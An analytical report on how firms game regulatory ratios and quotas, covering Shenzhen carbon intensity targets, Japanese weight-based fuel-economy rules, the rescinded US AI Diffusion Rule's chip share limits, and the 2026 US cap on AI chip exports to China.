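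Megawatt-hours and tonnes of steel are hard to inflate because someone has to buy them. Shenzhen's local carbon market, which is separate from the national one, uses a denominator that is easier to inflate: value added, or a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys. The Shenzhen Ecology and Environment Bureau bases each manufacturer's target on the firm's own past emissions per yuan of value added. A firm already in the scheme starts from its 2021–2023 average and must cut it every year. The required cut is larger for firms that emit more per yuan relative to their industry, ranging from 0.51 percent for the cleanest to 5.47 percent for those 10 to 20 percent above the average.

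Value added depends on prices as well as production. A manufacturer that sells to a sister company could charge it more, and so report higher value added and lower carbon intensity without changing what it makes or burns. The formula allows this, though that doesn't show that Shenzhen's firms have done it. The formula also gives a firm a reason not to cut its intensity too fast, because a low-intensity year reduces the average used to set its later targets.

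### The falsified coal tests of 2022

Power plants in the national market found it easier to change the numerator, their reported emissions. A plant calculates its emissions from the amount of coal it burns and the coal's carbon content, which a laboratory has to test. Plants without valid tests had to use a default value, which regulators had set roughly a quarter above typical test results to encourage testing. Using the default, a plant that emitted 1 million tonnes would report about 1.25 million. At 50 yuan a tonne, the extra allowances would cost it about 12 million yuan, far more than a false laboratory report.

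In March 2022 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment publicly named four consulting and testing companies for bad data. Inspectors had found fabricated coal samples, altered test reports and careless verification. Some of the companies worked for the power plants as advisers or supposedly independent checkers, so the regulator had been relying on firms whose customers wanted low emissions figures.

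That year the ministry tightened the rules on sampling and lowered the default value by about 8 percent, which reduced the reward for a false test. The State Council, China's cabinet, followed with carbon trading regulations that took effect in May 2024. The Shenzhen Ecology and Environment Bureau says they make data quality a matter of law.

### Uncertain growth and the move to absolute caps

Intensity targets suit a government that doesn't know how fast its economy will grow. A country that expects GDP to rise by 30 percent in five years can promise to cut intensity by 18 percent or to cap emissions at 6.6 percent above today's level. If the forecast is right, both targets allow the same emissions.

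| GDP growth over five years | Change in emissions allowed by the 18% intensity target | Cut in intensity needed to meet the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5.7% | 7.3% |
| 30% | +6.6% | 18.0% |
| 45% | +18.9% | 26.5% |

An intensity target fixes the required improvement in efficiency, while a cap fixes total emissions. A poor country that grows faster than expected may find a cap far too strict and abandon it. Holland and colleagues give the example of a Californian market in air pollution permits, which almost collapsed during the state's electricity crisis because critics blamed its rigid limits for high power prices. A limit on emissions per unit of output would have allowed more pollution when demand was high.

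The first row of the table shows the intensity target's weakness. When growth is lower than expected, the intensity target becomes the stricter of the two, which a government in a slump is unlikely to welcome. The target works smoothly only if emissions fall in proportion to GDP. In China after 2020 they did not, because the government supported growth through heavy industry.

Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* objects that intensity targets let emissions climb, and says that good international practice is to move to absolute targets. China plans to do so in stages. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, carbon intensity remains the main measure until 2030, after which an absolute cap on emissions is to replace it. The Center for Global Sustainability's *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (2026) found that by February 2026, 30 provincial governments had included control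 of both total emissions and intensity in their recommendations for the new plan. But Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* says that the central government announced no national cap in March, partly because of economic uncertainty. Guidance from August 2025 calls for caps in the carbon market, first in industries with stable emissions and then across the whole market by 2030.

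A cap takes GDP out of the calculation, but someone still has to decide which emissions count. Myllyvirta warns that gaps in the new accounts could let China declare an emissions peak while its actual emissions keep rising. The specialists writing for Dialogue Earth reply that officials will judge the peak from the full inventory, which the annual intensity figure does not affect.

### Heavier cars in Japan

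China's carbon market gave small coal units a looser benchmark than large ones. Japan did something similar with cars, and researchers can see whether manufacturers there changed their products to reach the looser standard. Since 1979 the Japanese government has set fuel-economy targets by weight. Under the targets for 2010, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had to travel 13 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and a car of exactly 1,520 kilograms only 10.5. A car that reached the threshold could therefore burn 24 percent more fuel per kilometre. Each manufacturer had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so making one model heavier also let it sell less efficient models elsewhere in its range.

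Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, describe such a rule as creating two incentives, one to save fuel and one to add weight. They looked for added weight by sorting every new model configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 a year, into 10-kilogram bins. Without the rule, the number of models should change smoothly from one bin to the next. They fitted a smooth curve through the bins that were not at a step in the target, then counted how many more models there were at each step than the curve predicted. This is the same bunching seen among banks near $10 billion, except that carmakers gather just above the line.

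At 1,520 kilograms they found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kilograms 8.5 times as many. In 2009 the government introduced new targets with steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This makes other explanations, such as a preference for round numbers, hard to defend.

Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of models heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. They assumed that the extra models at each weight step had moved up by no more than one step, so the figure for added weight is probably too low. They also counted models rather than sales, so the share of cars on the road that became heavier may not be 10 percent.

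The added weight worked against the purpose of the rule, since heavier cars burn more fuel. It also made the roads more dangerous for other people. Ito and Sallee put the safety cost at about $2,000 for each car affected. By their back-of-the-envelope estimate, if a tenth of the 5 million cars sold each year were affected, the total would be $1 billion a year, or 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

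In a second test, Ito and Sallee followed 675 models sold in both 2008 and 2012. From 2009, buyers received about $1,000 towards any car that beat the new target for its weight. Most of the ordinary cars that came to qualify had become both more efficient and heavier. Kei cars, the very small cars with engines under 0.66 litres, mostly became more efficient and slightly lighter. The target hardly varied with weight in their range, so adding weight would hardly have made it easier to meet.

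Weight-based targets are meant to spread the cost of compliance more evenly, since a single target for all cars would cost the makers of large cars much more than the makers of small ones. Ito and Sallee's simulations confirmed that the weight-based rule was cheaper overall than a flat target that every manufacturer had to meet alone. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that it was twice as expensive as a flat target with tradable credits. Under a flat target with trading, a maker of large cars can pay a maker of small ones to exceed the target, and nobody gains by adding weight. Japan did not allow trading between manufacturers.

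The rules still required better fuel economy. DieselNet's *Japan* estimates that passenger cars meeting the 2015 targets would average 16.8 kilometres per litre, 23.5 percent more than in 2004. Those targets also used more and narrower weight steps, so a manufacturer gained less by reaching each one, but Ito and Sallee still found cars clustered at most of them. For 2030 Japan has replaced the steps with a smooth curve. A manufacturer no longer has a reason to aim for exactly 1,520 kilograms, but every added kilogram still lowers the target a little.

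## The US AI Diffusion Rule: share limits and chip quotas in one regulation

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government published in January 2025, set share limits for approved companies and fixed limits on total processing performance (TPP) for most other buyers. Under the share limits, a cloud company could have raised the number of chips it was free to install in Malaysia or Brazil by building more data centres in the United States, much as Japanese carmakers could loosen their fuel-economy targets by making cars heavier. No company had to comply with either kind of limit, because the Commerce Department dropped the rule two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025. The discussion of gaming below is therefore based on the rule's text and on predictions made at the time.

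### Who could buy how many chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted most low-risk sales. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely barred. All other countries faced numerical limits. According to the law firm O'Melveny, these would have included India, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel.

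Chips could reach a capped country by four routes.

| Route | Limit | In Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000, shared by all buyers |
| "National" authorisation | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
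| "Universal" authorisation | 7% of the company's own total per country | depends on the company |

A company could apply for universal authorisation only if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. Once approved, it could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. A US company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

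The bureau gave two main reasons for controlling sales to friendly countries. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, and developers need very large clusters to train the most advanced models. The bureau therefore let small orders through and focused on large ones. It set the national allowances at about the size of cluster it expected leading developers to have needed a year earlier. It also thought US companies would have to build abroad to stay ahead, and the White House said universal status would let them expand "rapidly and flexibly" while frontier training stayed at home.

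In addition to the share limits, the rule barred approved companies from training closed models above 10^26 FLOP outside the United States and the allies without permission. A company with a very large total might have put an enormous cluster in one capped country while staying within the share limits, but it would have needed permission to train a frontier model of its own there.

### What counted in a company's total

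The denominator was the company's "total AI computing power". The bureau defined this as the combined TPP of all chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned, counting only chips above the export-control line. A chip was above the line if it scored at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 with a high score for its size. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, fell below the line, so it counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

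The rule counted chips by ownership, so a rented chip counted toward its owner's total. Suppose a cloud company owned 600,000 H100s, most of them in the United States, and rented another 400,000 in Texas. It could place 42,000 in any one capped country. If it bought the rented chips, its limit would rise to 70,000, although nobody had installed a new chip. Reducing the numerator would have been harder, because if the company sold its Malaysian chips to an investor and rented them back, the investor would have needed its own authorisation, with its own limits.

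The total also included old chips, and the definition did not require them to be switched on. An Nvidia A100, which dates from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of an H100's. A company at its 7 percent limit in a country could have placed about 2,400 more H100s there by keeping 100,000 A100s in an American warehouse instead of scrapping them. By contrast, the bureau did not count chips that had arrived before 2025 toward the country quotas.

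The text was less clear about sister companies. It named only "subsidiary and parent entities", whereas the same regulation's exception for chip manufacturing named "other subsidiaries of the same parent". A lawyer could have argued that the total excluded a sister company's chips. That reading would have helped a group whose sister company held chips abroad and hurt one whose sister company held them at home.

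The regulation's reporting dates were also inconsistent. The bureau measured the 50 percent home share on "the reporting dates", which one paragraph gave as 1 February and 1 August, but elsewhere the regulation set the deadlines for half-yearly reports at 15 January and 15 July. It gave no measurement date for the 25 and 7 percent limits, which presumably applied all year round.

A US company below its home share could in principle have bought rented chips in late January and sold them back in February, much as Lehman moved securities off its books at the end of a quarter. Moving chips between countries for a single day would have been less practical, because a universal company had to give the bureau 60 days' notice of such transfers.

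Companies would have supplied all these figures themselves. The bureau could inspect their records and sites, and withdraw the authorisation of a company that broke the conditions.

### Where the share overtook the quota

A company with one million H100-equivalents (its chips' total TPP divided by an H100's) could have placed 7 percent of them, or 70,000, in one capped country. That is more than the roughly 50,000 that the country's other buyers would have had to share for three years under the ordinary quota. The two amounts would be equal for a company with about 714,000 H100-equivalents.

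| Company's total, in H100-equivalents | Most in one capped country (7%) | Most in all capped countries (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 714,000 | 50,000 | 178,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 250,000 |
| 4,570,000 | 320,000 | 1,142,500 |

In the table's first row, a company with 20,000 chips would have got less from universal status than from the small-order exception, which let any eligible buyer have 1,700 chips a year. In the last row, the 7 percent share reaches 320,000 chips, the 2027 limit for a company with national status. A US company with one million chips that cared mainly about one country might therefore have preferred national status, which would eventually have allowed it 320,000 chips there instead of 70,000. But it would have needed a separate approval for each country and an agreement between that country's government and the United States, and it would have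 had to give the bureau a list of its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that Universal companies' chips did not count against a country's quota. Four such companies with a million H100s each could together have put 280,000 into a country where all buyers without special status had to share a quota of 50,000.

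The fixed amounts would also have covered fewer chips each year as chips got faster. Patel, Nishball and Xie, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that 790 million TPP was equal to 49,901 H100s but only 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300s, which were due later that year. A single company building a cluster of that size, for around $1 billion, would have used up a country's quota until 2028. The share limits would not have tightened in this way, because faster chips raise a company's total along with its foreign installations.

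Chipmakers could also have stretched the fixed amounts by advertising lower speeds, since the TPP formula uses the manufacturer's advertised peak speed. Patel and colleagues noted that no user could get within 25 percent of the H100's advertised speed, and thought the rule might lead Nvidia and AMD to publish more realistic numbers. If Nvidia had cut its figure by a quarter and the bureau had accepted it, the same quota would have covered a third more H100s. The shares of a universal company with only H100s would not have changed, since the numerator and denominator would have shrunk by the same proportion.

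### Building at home to place more abroad

Chips in the capped country counted toward a company's total, so a company at the 7 percent limit needed 93 more chips elsewhere for every seven it added there. To add 50,000 H100s in Malaysia, it would have had to add about 664,000 somewhere else. At roughly $1 billion per 50,000 H100-equivalents, as Patel and colleagues estimate, it would have had to spend about $13 billion on construction elsewhere to be allowed to spend $1 billion in Malaysia, and no company would build data centres for that reason alone.

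A company that was already expanding in the United States, however, would have gotten the increase without extra spending. If its total computing power doubled, its allowance in every capped country would also have doubled, without government approval. A US company could even have raised its allowance in Malaysia by building in Norway, as long as at least half of its computing power stayed in the United States and at least three quarters stayed in the United States and allied countries combined.

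Building at home to earn more room abroad would have been close to what the government wanted, unlike the transfers of government-bond desks in the 1990s. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries as one of the rule's aims. A company that bought chips it already rented would have complied with the rule without serving that aim.

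The largest companies also had little reason to inflate their figures. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centres, expected all the major US cloud companies to stay well above the 50 and 75 percent minimums for the next few years. The 7 percent limit was the most likely to constrain them, because demand was concentrated in a few places. Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

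By contrast, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chipmakers, objected in its comments on the rule that the share limits tied American companies' foreign growth to their domestic growth without helping them build at home. A company that could not get enough electricity for a new site in Virginia would have had to limit its growth in India as well.

### Small orders through several buyers

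The small-order exception was the easiest limit to stretch. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and the chips did not count toward the country's quota. Ten unrelated companies in one country, each buying the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027, could together have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the entire quota, without using any of it.

The drafters tried to stop companies from gaining extra allowances through subsidiaries. The regulation defined the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips, so a group had one allowance however many companies it set up. The bureau's introduction to the rule described the buyer only as the entity that owned the chips. On that reading, a group with ten subsidiaries would have had ten allowances. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule's definition also conflicted with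 the one in the rest of the export regulations.

The parent test did not catch companies that were separate or looked separate. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that a buyer that had used up its allowance could purchase through a company that had not. The rule banned resale within the country under the exception, but exporters generally can't see what customers do with their chips. Buyers might not have needed to resell them, because the exception limited only how many chips each company owned. Ten owners could have put their chips in the same building and rented them all to one customer, provided the customer's use was otherwise lawful.

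The bureau would have enforced the limit mainly through paperwork. Before a sale, the buyer had to certify that it had not exceeded the limit, and the exporter had to send the bureau a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to report in advance any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. With enough staff, the bureau could have used these documents to add up one buyer's purchases from different sellers, but not to detect that two buyers were working together.

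Patel and colleagues called the exception a loophole. They thought smugglers already moving chips in small quantities could continue much as before, though with more of a paper trail, and pointed out that Huawei had long used networks of shell companies to get round other chip controls. They also noted that the exception made buying easier in much of the Middle East and Central Asia, where any purchase had previously needed a licence.

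The White House defended the exception by saying that the overwhelming majority of orders were harmless and fell under the limit, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Licensing each one would have taken officials' time away from the large clusters that worried them. This is a sound argument for an exception, but it would also have supported a lower limit or a count that grouped buyers using the same data centre.

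### The race for each country's quota

The ordinary quota gave companies a reason to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed. The bureau counted chips against a country's 790 million TPP when it granted a licence, and once that was used up, its policy was to refuse further applications. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that companies would apply early and inflate their requests, both to secure a share of the quota and to keep competitors out. CSIS expected the same, and asked how the bureau would choose between companies that applied at about the same time for the last of a country's quota.

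The rule partly addressed this by requiring each application to include a purchase order for the actual chips and by generally limiting licences to one year. But the order could be conditional on getting the licence, so a company risked little by placing one. The bureau promised to publish how much of each quota it had licensed. The tally on its website dates from 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

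The Semiconductor Industry Association said that a single large cloud company could fill a country's whole quota and leave nothing for other providers. A company's chips no longer counted toward the quota once it had universal status, so this was mainly a danger while applications were pending or if the government rejected them. The association also argued, more broadly, that universal status would create a global oligopoly of a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American ones. Patel and colleagues agreed, and described the rule as regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The 7 percent share supports this view, because a percentage limit allows the most chips to the companies that are already largest.

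Critics also objected that every capped country had the same basic quota, so India would have had the same limit as Luxembourg, which has roughly one two-thousandth of its population. Another objection was that 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Czechia, were outside the group of 18 allies. A government could double its country's quota to about 100,000 H100s by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security, but that didn't make the quotas more proportionate to need.

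The association also feared that some countries would exceed their quotas without gaining any computing power. A separate US rule from the same week presumed that most advanced silicon wafers were AI chips until someone showed otherwise. Wafers often cross several borders before they become finished chips, and the association argued that the bureau would count them again at each stop. The Diffusion Rule exempted shipments for manufacturing from the quotas, but the association considered the exemption too narrow because it left out repair and refurbishment.

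Its most serious warning was that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and it pointed to the overseas expansion of Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses. Patel and colleagues rejected this argument. They expected total chip shipments to hold up reasonably well as demand moved to the United States, its allies and the large American cloud companies, while data-centre operators in places like Malaysia bore the losses. The rule never took hold, so nobody can say which forecast was right.

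### Non-enforcement and rescission

Industry and foreign governments protested, as Morrison Foerster recounts, and on 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime the rule's text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

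GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a 12 May decision by Congress's audit office, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It held that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

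The delay created uncertainty about an older requirement to obtain a licence for sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another. When the department stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The department did not confirm that it did until its guidance of 31 May 2026.

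The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November and stated that the rule "has never been enforced". It removed the share limits, the country quotas and the small-order exception. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of US controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

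The bureau now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company that would have had to keep its Malaysian chips below 7 percent of its total can now install any number there, unless it sells so much of the computing power to Chinese customers that it needs a licence under the separate control on remote access.

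## US limits on AI chips for China: a 50 percent share and a 12 million TPP line

In January 2026, eight months after dropping the Diffusion Rule's share limits, the Commerce Department put a share limit on chip sales to China. Chinese purchases of a chip such as the H200 may not exceed half of American purchases. In November the department added a fixed threshold for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. There is little evidence yet on either limit, because exporters have shipped very few chips to China under the January rule and the second rule took effect only on 19 November. The evidence consists mainly of the two regulations and of licence records that a congressional committee published that month.

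### What the 50 percent limit counts

Before January, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now judges them case by case if the exporter makes a set of certifications, one of which concerns the 50 percent limit. Applications without these certifications still face the presumption of denial. The new policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just under the TPP limit. AMD launched it in 2024, so the bureau fitted the limit to an existing chip.

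The denominator is total shipments of the chip to the United States since its launch, so it can only rise. It still includes an H200 that an American cloud company later scraps, moves to Malaysia or sells second-hand, because the bureau counts chips by their destination when the seller shipped them.

This could matter if American owners sold their used chips to China. Suppose they had bought 1.7 million H200s and then exported 850,000 of them. Exports would be exactly at the limit, since 850,000 is half of 1.7 million, but the United States would have only 850,000 H200s left, as many as China. If the bureau subtracted exported chips from the American total, the limit would be

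N ≤ 0.5 × (1.7 million − N)

which gives about 567,000 chips. This is an extreme case, and each sale would still need a licence. There is also a good reason for the simpler count. A regulator can check a sale against an invoice, but it would have to follow millions of chips for years to know which ones were still running in the United States.

The H200 total has almost stopped rising. American buyers moved to newer chips in early 2025, and Janet Egan and James Sanders expect little further growth (*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, CNAS, 2026). Because the total is nearly constant, the 50 percent limit works much like a fixed cap for this chip.

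Nvidia could raise the number of H200s it may sell to China by selling more at home, but 100,000 additional chips for China would require 200,000 additional American sales. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the H200 on the same production lines as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Its chief executive had described capacity on its most advanced lines as "about three times short" of demand. Nvidia would therefore give up sales of its better chips to make older ones. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from American customers.

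Shipping H200s to a friendly buyer would be cheaper. The bureau requires the American customers to be commercial and the chips to be for use in the United States, but it does not require the customers to be independent of the seller. By contrast, the laboratory that tests the chips before export must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. A chipmaker could lend a cloud company the money to buy its unsold H200s, and each chip would enlarge the denominator.

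### What counts as the same chip

The bureau identifies a product by five specifications: its TPP, its memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, the amount of memory in the package and its peak power consumption. Only American sales of the same product count in the denominator. A chip that a company sold only in China would have a denominator of zero and therefore a limit of zero, which discourages chipmakers from designing new chips just for China in this performance range.

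These specifications separate chips with similar TPP. The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but less memory and lower memory bandwidth, so it has its own American total and its own allowance. CNAS's figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 2.3 million H100s by the end of 2025. If 85 percent of them went to American customers, the H100's allowance would be about 980,000 chips. If the bureau instead treated the two chips as one product, Nvidia could fill the combined allowance of about 1.83 million entirely with H200s.

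A strict reading of the bureau's list could also treat the H200 as two products with separate limits, because Nvidia sells it as a module that draws up to 700 watts and as a slower card that draws up to 600. An exporter would prefer to count them together if Chinese buyers wanted only the faster version.

The exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and the independent laboratory has to confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. These checks should make it hard to pass off a faster chip as an H200, but the laboratory does not check how many H200s American customers bought.

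### CNAS's estimate of the limit

Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes sales by chip, so outsiders have to estimate the limit. CNAS started with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025. CNAS attributed 2 million of them to the H200, which reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024.

For the American share, CNAS used Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's computing power in such clusters, and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5 percent. The American share of the non-Chinese total was therefore about 87 percent, which CNAS gave as roughly 85. These are the inputs to the calculation in the first section:

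2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Both inputs, total H200 sales and the American share, are rough. The share is based on where computing power was located in early 2025, and H200 buyers may have been distributed differently. If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s and 75 percent had gone to American buyers, the limit would be about 560,000. With 2.5 million sold and a 90 percent share, it would be about 1.1 million.

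CNAS did the same calculation for AMD's MI325X and found that the limit would have let China import about 890,000 H200-equivalents of the two chips together. It expected Chinese factories to make 390,000 in 2026, the average of two forecasts. Imports on that scale could triple the computing power that China adds in a year, even though the limit was meant to keep China's capabilities from exceeding America's.

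The 50 percent cap would loosen if the government extended it to chips that Americans are still buying in large numbers, and CNAS warns against doing so. By the SemiAnalysis figures, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100. For every million GB300s that Americans bought, China could buy 500,000, with the computing power of about 1.9 million H200s, which is more than twice the whole H200 allowance.

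### Licences for 879,868 chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the bureau's records of licences to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports requests for 3,444,160 chips and approvals for 879,868, spread over 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia accounted for 579,868 of the approved chips and AMD for 300,000.

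The approved total looks close to CNAS's 890,000. But the limit applies to each chip separately, and the two companies had very different sales.

CNAS estimated that AMD's worldwide MI325X sales equaled 97,000 H200s in computing power. The same calculation as for Nvidia gives a limit of about 41,000 H200-equivalents, or roughly 31,000 MI325X chips, since each has about 1.3 times the TPP of an H200.

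| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide sales, from CNAS | 2,000,000 | about 73,000 |
| American sales at 85% | 1,700,000 | about 62,000 |
| 50% limit | 850,000 | about 31,000 |
| Chips approved for China | 579,868 | 300,000 |
| Approved chips as a share of the limit | 68% | about 960% |
| American sales needed for the approved chips to fit | 1,160,000 | 600,000 |

Nvidia's approvals fit under the limit unless CNAS overestimated American sales by almost half. AMD's exceed it nearly ten times over.

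This comparison is only useful if AMD's licences are for the MI325X and not another chip, such as the weaker MI308, which AMD designed for China. According to J News Network, the bureau's summary of the approvals lists the MI325X. An error in the sales estimate is more plausible, since outsiders know less about AMD's sales than about Nvidia's, but it would have to be very large. AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers, and CNAS estimates that it shipped about 73,000 worldwide.

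The most likely explanation is that the limit applies to shipments rather than approvals. The bureau requires that the computing power "exported to China or Macau" be no more than half the American total. An exporter can also get case-by-case review of its application by promising to submit the certification before the chips leave the country. AMD could therefore hold licences for 300,000 chips and comply by shipping 31,000.

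Part of the total may also fall outside the rule, because the records start in December 2025, a month before the rule took effect. The bureau can depart from its own policy. CNAS called the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint" because the administration could approve exports above the limit whenever it wanted.

The records show that the licences themselves would not hold AMD to the limit, but not that AMD or the bureau broke the rule. If AMD began shipping in quantity, enforcing the limit would depend on AMD's own certification and on whether the bureau checked it against a running count of exports.

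Such a count would matter for Nvidia too, because each exporter can have many licences. If the limit is 850,000 chips and the bureau receives ten applications for 100,000 each before anything has shipped, each application fits under the limit, but together they come to a million. The bureau has to either subtract chips from the limit as it licenses them, as it would have done with the Diffusion Rule's country quotas, or add up exports as they happen.

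### Requests, subsidiaries and intermediaries

Exporters asked for almost four times as many chips as the bureau approved. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, more than half of CNAS's estimate of the limit for all of China. The chip industry had predicted that the Diffusion Rule would lead companies to ask for more chips than they needed, and these requests look similar. They could also reflect real demand, since Chinese companies had been short of advanced chips for years. Either way, exporters have good reason to ask for a lot under a ratio limit with no published balance.

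The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports another 150,000 for "Tencent and its subsidiaries", twice Alibaba's amount. The records also include a parent company and its subsidiary, each licensed for 75,000 chips. If officials meant to limit each customer to 75,000 chips, counting the two companies separately doubled the group's allowance. The 50 percent limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies to total exports of a chip to China, regardless of who receives them.

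All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr reports that the Pentagon added some customers only after the bureau approved their licences. Being listed does not by itself stop a company from buying chips.

Mast's committee also described three intermediaries on several of Nvidia's applications as possible fronts for smuggling: Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. It cited public reports about the risk that their chips would end up elsewhere. If such a company did pass chips on, they would still count as exports to China under the 50 percent limit, but the transfer would break the conditions on who may use them.

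### Very few shipments

Hardly any of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The bureau marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the documents do not confirm deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said only that it complied with US export law.

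Beijing may have done more than Washington to keep exports low. In January, CNAS reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents not to let H200s in, and that officials had told Chinese technology companies to buy them only if necessary. CNAS suggested that this ambiguity kept up demand for domestic producers such as Huawei and gave China leverage in trade talks. With so few exports, the 50 percent limit has probably never stopped a shipment, so nobody can tell from this year's figures whether exporters would comply with it.

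### Checking the exporter's figures

CNAS thought the rule's safeguards were "almost entirely unenforceable", mainly because a buyer in China can pass the chips to someone else or rent out their computing power over the internet. The bureau asks exporters to collect their customers' screening procedures and a list of intended remote users, but CNAS doubted that a company like Alibaba would report customers against the wishes of the Chinese government. It also noted that Huawei had apparently obtained almost three million TSMC-made chips through another company, Sophgo. CNAS thought technology that checks a chip's location could help, but not against remote use.

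CNAS was equally sceptical of the promise that sales to China would not delay American orders. TSMC's production lines were oversubscribed and one of the main suppliers of high-speed memory was sold out through 2026, so CNAS could not see how an exporter could credibly make that promise. The promise also covers only American customers, so a chipmaker could put Chinese orders ahead of Japanese or German ones.

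The 50 percent limit is easier to enforce than these conditions. Exporters must declare shipments abroad, so the bureau can add up the numerator from its own records. It has no such record of the denominator, because sales between American companies require no export declaration. But only a few companies make these chips, and the bureau expected the new policy to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year, so it could ask for invoices with each one. Its staff would find an exaggerated sales figure more easily than a chip that had moved from one Chinese data centre to another.

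The government also earns money from these sales. The day after the bureau announced the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on H200s and MI325Xs. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can tax them as imports. This revenue gives the bureau less reason to count strictly when it applies the 50 percent cap.

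### A fixed threshold for rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it was bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

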